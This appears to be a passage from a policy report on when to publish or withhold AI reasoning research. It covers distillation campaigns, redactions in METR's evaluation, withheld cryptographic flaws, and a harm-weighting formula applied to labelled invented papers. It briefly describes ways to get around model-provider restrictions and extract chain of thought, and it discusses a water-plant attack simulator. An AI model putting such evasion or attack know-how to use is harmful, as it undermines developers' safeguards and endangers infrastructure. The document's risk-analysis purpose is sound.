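The delay gave some protection against misuse because, until open models caught up, anyone who wanted o1's level of reasoning had to get it through a company that could watch for abuse and close accounts. The amount of harm this prevented is hard to estimate but was probably small, since R1 was of limited help with real software in early 2025. It is also hard to name anything defenders could have replaced or repaired in those months to prepare for an open reasoning model.

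Secrecy also hindered safety research. Yong and Bach had to read and alter their models' reasoning to study how it led to harmful answers, and nobody outside OpenAI could have done that with o1.

### Copying the answers instead of the method

A competitor doesn't need the method if it can distil the model, and distillation may take as few as 1,000 worked answers. Hiding o1's raw reasoning may therefore have protected OpenAI's lead better than hiding its algorithm did, because competitors could see only the answers and a summary of the reasoning.

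In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of copying American models on a huge scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

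The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the scale and to the methods the companies allegedly used to get around restrictions. These include spreading requests over many providers, buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and connecting through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". The agencies also describe tactics for extracting a model's chain of thought, so hiding the reasoning may be a weaker barrier than it appears.

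The agencies write that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to obtain reasoning abilities, among other things, for R1 and V3. This appears to conflict with what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees, that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek used another company's model, or used the answers for something else, such as grading. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in denying the charge, and the agencies in protecting American companies. DeepSeek's experiment with an Alibaba model that predated o1 suggests that copying could have helped but wasn't essential.

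The agencies also describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, and say it makes training a leading model much quicker and cheaper. If they are right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by protecting their models' outputs better, but if the agencies overstate distillation's importance, Chinese companies would still catch up and the protection would only delay them somewhat.

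Guarding models' answers more closely would mainly slow large developers. A company might notice millions of coordinated requests, but someone who collects 1,000 worked answers over a few weeks looks like any other customer. A fraudster can also skip the American models and train on answers from R1, whose terms allow it. Training on a model's answers can copy its abilities but not its filters, which are separate from the answers.

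### Evidence that only METR saw

In November 2026, Anthropic withheld the evidence about how fast its own research was going. The company had given METR access to internal data to measure how much AI was speeding up the work. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

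This affects how long everyone has to prepare for misuse. A bank or hospital that expects models to reach a certain level of hacking ability in two years, based on the earlier pace, may have only one year.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

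The reason is believable. METR saw how Anthropic divides its computing power between kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, and how its unreleased models score. A competitor could use this to decide where to spend its own money, and if it was careless about safeguards, more misuse could result. But the same information is valuable to Anthropic simply because its rivals don't have it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) separates information that malicious people could use from commercially sensitive information, and gives compute and training details as examples of the second. By that division, much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report was probably sensitive mainly for commercial reasons.

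Withholding results deprived readers of a good deal of evidence. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone who sees only these numbers could argue that progress has barely sped up or that its pace has almost tripled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also points out that although METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis may be what a government would most want to check.

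More readers might also have improved the conclusions, because a second opinion helps more with ambiguous evidence than with a plain measurement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together.

METR had negotiated one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what was withheld.

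Outside scrutiny of this kind has already caught problems. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions. In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), which readers of the public version alone would have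 had little reason to suspect.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, writing that the refusal added to concerns about companies "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety", and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

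Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic says it fears that other developers will read the evidence, and a parliamentary committee does not train models. A copy might leak, but Anthropic could let members read it in a supervised room, or show it to the British government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. Refusing access to everyone except a small evaluation team makes sense if the aim is to protect a trade secret above all else. It is harder to justify as a safety measure, because it excludes the people who would have to act on the warning.

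### The cryptographic weaknesses

The strongest case for secrecy involves a specific finding that the laboratories withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

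The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted internal access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Withholding research resembles coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, gives them time to do so, and then publishes the details. The details stay secret while the flaw is dangerous, and once it is fixed they are nearly useless to an attacker.

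Coordinated disclosure fits cryptography imperfectly, because thousands of organisations have to change their own systems and nobody can send them all a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to switch their own systems to the post-quantum standards and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. New cryptography also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and may decrypt later. The companies have not given a date for publishing the details, although coordinated disclosure normally includes one.

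Even so, defenders can act on this warning without knowing which algorithm is weak. A hospital, for example, can follow the advice to move to the new standards. Naming the algorithm would help it decide which systems to change first, but would also show attackers where to look. The official warnings of 2 December were less helpful about how quickly to move. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments.

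Anthropic had, by contrast, published an earlier discovery. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released in July, describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers no targets and warned people who were considering HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought AI could hardly have become good at this work at a better time, because the world is choosing new algorithms and needs to know which ones can withstand attack. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether anyone still relies on what was broken.

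### Requests to stop looking

The government may have wanted to restrict the research as well as the release of its results. The New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the companies nor the agency had confirmed or denied this by 4 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

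VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, similarly reports that the administration asked the laboratories to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause.

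If officials did ask for a pause, they had a reasonable argument. Nobody can steal a result that does not exist yet, and the laboratories are responsible for their own security. A pause would also leave less for a disgruntled employee to leak.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She said nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their statement and add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but events support her view, because the two made discoveries of this kind within months of each other. They don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, but the timing suggests that such discoveries depend more on having a good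 enough model than on any one group's ingenuity.

The time available may be short. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer of 2026. Casper and colleagues cite a lag of six to 12 months for open models, which might therefore make similar discoveries between early and mid-2027. That is about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems, and most organisations will be slower. The estimate is very rough, because the companies used unreleased models and perhaps far more computing power than most attackers have. Still, it is a reason to tell people to hurry rather than rely on the discoveries staying secret.

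A pause in research can also leave defenders worse off than withholding results would. Researchers who withhold an attack can still tell everyone to replace the weak algorithm. If they stop looking, they may never learn that it needs replacing, and they may miss a weakness in the replacement too.

### What could serve as a patch for a method

Reinforcement learning that makes a model better at finding software flaws is working as its developers intended, so a training method like o1's has no defect to fix. The safety examples that Yong and Bach added to a reasoning dataset can help counter an accidental loss of refusals, but someone intent on misuse can leave them out.

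The nearest equivalent is to strengthen whatever people would use the method to attack. For hacking, a developer can let defenders use a new model before anyone else, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, so that they can find and repair flaws. This helps only to the extent that people install the repairs. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in widely used programs, and defenders fix 60 of them before its release. If half of users install the updates, an attacker with the model can still exploit 70% of the original openings, counting each flaw on each user's computer as one opening. A longer delay would let defenders fix more flaws and more users update, but with diminishing returns, since the last flaws usually take the longest to fix and the last users are the slowest to update.

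Defenses against other kinds of misuse work less well than a patch. Banks can delay unusual payments, which stops some fraud, but there is no comparable fix for people's willingness to trust a convincing caller. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and orders more strictly, but that would protect against only some biological threats, and it could take longer to put in place than o1's method stayed secret.

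All of these preparations require knowing what is coming. A bank can prepare for more persuasive fraud without seeing the training algorithm, but it needs to know that models are becoming more persuasive, and roughly how fast. A laboratory that keeps its method secret therefore has more reason to share its evidence about abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this for cryptography when they withheld the attack and publicised the need to migrate. For research acceleration, Anthropic let METR publish the warning but withheld most of what outsiders would need to judge how seriously to take it.

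A university group with a new variant of GRPO has less reason to withhold it than any of these companies. Many other groups are working on similar ideas, so the algorithm would probably not stay secret for long. Withholding it would delay other researchers by a few months, and banks and software companies would have nothing to fix in the meantime. The group has more reason to wait if it has trained its model on real programs and found flaws that nobody has fixed. It can report those flaws to the programs' owners, wait for the repairs, and then publish the environment along with the paper.

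## How to weigh a reasoning paper before publication

Whether a group should publish its work depends on who might misuse it, how much it would help them, and how soon someone else would publish the same thing. Authors rarely state these judgements. If they write each one down as a number, even a rough one, a reviewer can see which matters most and question it.

### Attackers, defenders and delay

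Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers or defenders more. OpenAI had delayed releasing the weights of GPT-2, a text-writing model, in 2019, and critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where coordinated disclosure is normal. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that publishing software flaws works because a program's maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Misuse of AI more often exploits social habits. In one fraud, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

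They tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. Such work may still be worth publishing, because their framework covers only security benefits.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The range differs for each part of a paper. An idea mostly helps highly skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

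Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, adds that drawing attention to true information can do harm even when the information is already public, because it saves an adversary from having to search for the best method. An impact statement can create this hazard if it singles out the most promising way to misuse a paper. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a coalition of companies and research groups, suggests that reviewers could read the full discussion of misuse and authors could publish a redacted version. But Bostrom also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since ignorance has its own dangers.

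In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed assessing the misuse of open models in six steps. The assessor names the threat and the likely misusers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk the model adds, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined left at least one step incomplete. In their own examples, open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in making sexual images of real people without consent. Assessments like these need a date, because models have since found thousands of unknown software flaws and the first judgement is now out of date.

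Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model, because the steps include no way to weigh the benefits against the risk.

### A formula for expected harm

For one group of misusers and one kind of misuse, authors can estimate the expected harm as

$$R = N \times \Delta p \times H \times T \times (1-s)$$

- $N$ is the number of attempts a year by people who would use the paper.
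- $\Delta p$ is the rise in an attempt's chance of success, compared with the best tools these people could already get.
- $H$ is the average harm from one success.
- $T$ is the number of years until they could get something equivalent elsewhere.
- $s$ is the share of the harm that safeguards would stop.

Authors who expect several kinds of misuser make a separate estimate for each and add the estimates together. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model's developer. Authors should state the gain in percentage points and the total in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, the same percentage rise in deaths would be far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

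Authors then compare this figure with the benefits, $B$, over the same period. These include the value to researchers and businesses and the harm that defenders prevent, which authors can estimate from the number of attacks, the fall in their success rate and the harm of each. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* defends publication partly through such a comparison. Its measurements should help defenders more than manipulators, because defenders need them to set priorities, while manipulators can already buy practical know-how.

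The most disputed term is $T$. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude from it the chance that another research group will publish the same result. They want authors to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the same worry about companies that count their competitors' expected models in the baseline. But a group should recognize that if a rival publishes the same result a month later, withholding it achieved only a month's delay.

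The dispute often matters less than it seems. If the benefits of publishing early also end when a rival publishes, $T$ multiplies both the harm and the benefit, so a shorter $T$ shrinks both but cannot change which is larger.

This is no longer true when attackers and defenders would wait different lengths of time for a substitute. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that well-funded attackers can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small defender may have none of these routes. Commey's model uses assumed rather than measured waiting times, averaging about 1.05 years for skilled attackers and 1.43 for defenders. At those rates, 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year without any release. Immediate release would raise the share with access at one year by 39 percentage points for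 skilled attackers and 50 for defenders, but by nearly 100 for opportunists with no other source. Whether withholding helps therefore depends on whether skilled attackers or opportunists do more harm.

Most of the other terms are also hard to measure. Police and insurance records give a rough rate for fraud, but they don't show how many fraudsters would train a model. Researchers could measure $\Delta p$ in a trial with a safe substitute task, but authors almost never have such a trial. The harm from an ordinary fraud is known fairly well, unlike that from a rare disaster. $T$ is known only afterwards, as with the 130 days between o1 and R1. The easiest term to test is $s$, because developers can try to remove their own safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises ignoring safeguards in some risk thresholds, which amounts to setting $s$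 to zero.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to begin despite these gaps. It uses historical rates and incident reports to estimate the risk that would exist without language models, then estimates how much risk the models add. A specialist reviews each scenario. For a reasoning paper, far more records will be available for the first estimate than for the second.

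### Three invented papers

The papers and figures below are invented, and the figures only show how the terms interact. In the first paper, a university group presents a training rule that raises a small model's mathematics score by two points. In the second, a company releases a large reasoning model and its training recipe. The model slightly outperforms the best open one. In the third, a simulator of a water-treatment plant rewards a model for disrupting the plant's controls, so that operators can learn to stop such attacks.

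| | Training rule | Large model, used by opportunists | Large model, used by skilled groups | Plant simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year ($N$) | 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Rise in chance of success ($\Delta p$) | 0.1 points | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
| Harm per success ($H$) | $100,000 | $20,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
| Years until an equivalent ($T$) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
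| Share of harm stopped ($s$) | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected harm ($R$) | $1,250 | $350,000 | $5 million | $250 million |

#### The training rule

Suppose research groups would use the rule 400 times a year and save $500 of computing each time. Over three months, they would save $50,000, or 40 times the expected harm. The benefit is so much larger because publication raises the fraudsters' chance of success only slightly. That rise would have to exceed four percentage points before publication did more harm than good. A two-point gain in mathematics on a small model could hardly raise their chances that much when they can already download much stronger models.

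The authors should publish the paper and code in full. Partnership on AI recommends that they discuss only the increase in ability that their own work makes possible, at a length proportionate to the contribution, and cite a fuller discussion of the general risk. Here they need only a few sentences, which should state the gain over the existing method, name the stronger models already available, and, if they tested the rule on a chat model, report whether it weakened refusals.

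A reviewer may fairly ask for that last comparison, or ask why the gain is described as important in the abstract but trivial in the impact statement. Partnership on AI expects some authors to play down their contribution to avoid discussing its risks. It would be unfair to demand a discussion of biological weapons from this paper's authors, who know no more about them than the reviewer does.

#### The large model

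The model's total expected harm is $5.35 million. If its benefits over the same six months are worth $8 million, release looks worthwhile, but not by much. Almost all the harm comes from skilled groups, so the result depends on how much the model helps them. If it raises their chance of success by half a percentage point, the total harm is $1.6 million. If it raises it by five points, the total is $12.85 million. Release does more harm than good once the increase passes about three points. Better refusals would change little, because even perfect ones would stop only the opportunists.

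The company should therefore focus on measuring how much skilled groups would gain, using the kind of worst-case test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Its statement should report the result, the hardware needed to run the model, and the amount of computing used to train it. Partnership on AI notes that the last figure helps readers judge which attackers could build a similar model.

The statement should also name the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using inconsistent baselines. In this example, the skilled groups gain two points over the best open model but might gain ten over a search engine, which would put their expected harm at $25 million. The comparison with the best open model estimates what this release adds, while the comparison with a search engine helps to show how far the risk from open models has risen over a series of releases.

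A reviewer may ask the company to compare its model with the best open one after removing the refusals from both, and to say what result would have stopped the release. No company can prove that a model adds no risk, so asking for such proof is unfair.

Staged release fits this paper best. Suppose the company offers the model only through its own service for three months, lets defenders use it to find and repair flaws, and then publishes the weights. Users might get three quarters of the benefit during those months, so the total benefit falls from $8 million to $7 million. If monitoring stops nearly all misuse of the service and the repairs halve the skilled groups' gain, the expected harm falls from $5.35 million to about $1.4 million. The advantage shrinks if defenders fix little in that time or if attackers misuse the service undetected.

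#### The plant simulator

Most of the simulator's benefit comes from the operators and security teams who defend water plants. Suppose their training with it lowers the success rate of 20 attacks a year by half a percentage point, which prevents $100 million of harm over two years. Access for everyone else adds $5 million in research value.

If the authors give the simulator only to vetted defenders, and it has a 2% chance of leaking immediately, the expected harm is $5 million. Releasing it to everyone would add $245 million of expected harm and only $5 million of benefit. Gated access is therefore much better than full release, and also better than withholding the simulator from the defenders.

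This result depends on how much harm a successful attack causes. If that were $5 million instead of $500 million, opening the simulator would add only about $2.5 million of harm, less than the extra research value. At $500 million, the authors could justify opening it only if it raised attackers' chance of success by less than about 0.1 percentage points. No realistic trial could establish that, because researchers would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%.

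The authors should say publicly that the simulator could train attackers, and state who can apply for access and what they have withheld. They can publish overall results but should not describe which attacks worked best. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure that lets outsiders check the evidence for a claim without receiving the capability itself.

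A reviewer may ask who will vet applicants, what happens after a leak, and whether the authors have told the makers of the control systems about any real flaws. The reviewer may also ask whether the paper needs a water plant. TMLR's *Ethics Guidelines* recommend replacing a potentially harmful application when it is incidental to the contribution. If the authors' main claim is about a new way to design rewards, they could demonstrate it on a simulated warehouse instead and publish everything.

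### Choosing a release option

Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones. They recommend full release if the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone alters the model, restricted or staged release if the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, and suspension if the model crosses a red line. Researchers publishing a paper can release more than weights, so they have more options.

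| Option | Whom it hinders | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nobody | The authors cannot take it back | The training rule |
| Staged release | Everyone, until a set date | Some benefits come later | The large model |
| Gated access | People without approval, until a leak | It excludes some honest researchers | The plant simulator |
| Code without data | People who cannot make the data themselves | Others find the results harder to reproduce | Worked answers from a strong model that is still private |
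| Withholding | Anyone who cannot rediscover the result | Outsiders can neither use nor check it | A severe, unrepaired weakness whose details few defenders need |

For the large model, the company can release the code but withhold the worked answers used in training while the model is available only through its service. Withholding them protects very little once the weights are public, as with R1.

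Both staged release and gated access are worth more if defenders act quickly. Commey counts a head start as successful only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of $\lambda$, and the release comes after $\tau$ years, the chance of success is

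$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

If defenders need six months on average ($\mu=2$) and skilled attackers work at the rate Commey assumes ($\lambda=0.95$), a three-month head start succeeds 35% of the time and a six-month one 52%. Even if the authors never release the work publicly, the success rate cannot exceed 68%, because some attackers find a substitute before defenders are ready. Helping defenders act faster may therefore achieve more than delaying release for longer.

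The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists responsible-use licences and acceptable-use policies among the ways to limit misuse, but these would hardly change $s$ for the skilled groups in the examples.

### If the numbers are guesses

The most obvious objection is that multiplying five guesses only makes them look scientific, and the errors can be large. If authors are typically wrong by a factor of three on each term, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five errors are in the same direction, the product will be wrong by a factor of 243.

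The training rule's benefit is 40 times its expected harm, and opening the plant simulator adds 49 times as much harm as benefit, so a twelvefold error would change neither decision. The large model's benefit is only 1.5 times its harm, so its authors need better evidence before they release the weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* similarly advises researchers to collect a larger sample when an experiment's confidence interval overlaps the threshold for intolerable risk.

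A single calculation should not settle a close case, as Commey's results show. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of values the modeller allows. Authors should therefore publish a range for each term as well as their best guess.

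The formula also expresses every harm in money, which works acceptably for fraud but badly for deaths. People who agree about the chance of an epidemic may still disagree about how much research value would justify increasing it. For harms of that kind, a venue could set a fixed limit on risk and apply it regardless of the benefits.

### Who should do the weighing

Reviewers are mostly machine-learning researchers, and few know how criminals work. Prunkl and colleagues cite evidence that the institutional boards that review experiments on people often reach different decisions, even though their task is much narrower than predicting misuse. They also describe a 2015 networking paper based on a study that used thousands of people's browsers, without asking them, to test for internet censorship. After long debates, the programme committee published the paper with a statement of its ethical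 concerns at the top.

But reviewers don't need to estimate every term. A machine-learning researcher is well placed to judge how much a method improves a model, how soon others will find it, and whether the model's safeguards survive further training. Specialists in crime, security or biology are better placed to estimate the number of attackers and the harm they could do. Partnership on AI recommends a similar division, in which ordinary reviewers judge whether the authors have considered the consequences properly and a separate, multidisciplinary panel decides what to do about serious risks. It also warns the panel not to rely only on the risks that authors disclose, because authors who disclose risks would then fare worse than those who hide them.

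Such a panel would be practical only if it reviewed few papers. It would review the large model and the plant simulator but not the training rule. Partnership on AI suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories. These levels would help editors decide which papers to send to the panel.

### Restriction and the large laboratories

Restrictions can also protect the companies that already lead. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Partnership on AI adds that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding work for safety or to protect its intellectual property. Staged release also costs money. Many university groups cannot afford to run a model as a service for three months, as a company can, and a rule requiring it would push them towards not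 publishing at all.

This objection is strongest for work like the large model, because outsiders can study it, adapt it and compete with its developer if it is open. Authors should count those advantages in $B$, and a conference or public body that asks a university to stage a release should help with hosting. The objection is much weaker for the plant simulator, because competition does not depend on everyone having a tool for attacking water supplies. In either case, authors who restrict access should say when the restriction ends and let an independent expert with no competing product inspect what they withheld.

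### When the preprint is already public

By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have often posted it online. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examines 54 papers on language-model agents for hacking. Of the papers that had appeared only as preprints, 68% released code or other materials, compared with 40% of the peer-reviewed ones. Peer review may have made authors more cautious, or cautious authors may have been more likely to go through it. Authors often recognised the danger and released their materials anyway. They acknowledged dual use in 19 of the 27 papers that released their code or prompts, compared with 12 of the 27 that withheld them.

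*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a much stricter solution, in which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results to a government-backed authority before publication. This would solve the timing problem, but the authority would still have to estimate the same uncertain terms. The paper acknowledges that the field has no strong basis for predicting how a given input to AI development will change what models can do. For ordinary reasoning papers, such a system would cause long delays and prevent little harm.

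Authors can weigh the misuse risk themselves before they post a paper. Partnership on AI advises research leaders to raise possible consequences when a project begins, while the team can still change its plans. The simulator's authors could choose a warehouse at that stage with little extra work. If they wait for the conference reviews, they may have to rebuild the simulator and repeat every experiment.

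A late review can still affect whatever the authors have not yet released. If a preprint describes the simulator but the software is still private, a reviewer can ask for gated access. If the software is already public, the reviewer can ask the authors to stop distributing it and warn plant operators, though neither step will recover copies already downloaded.
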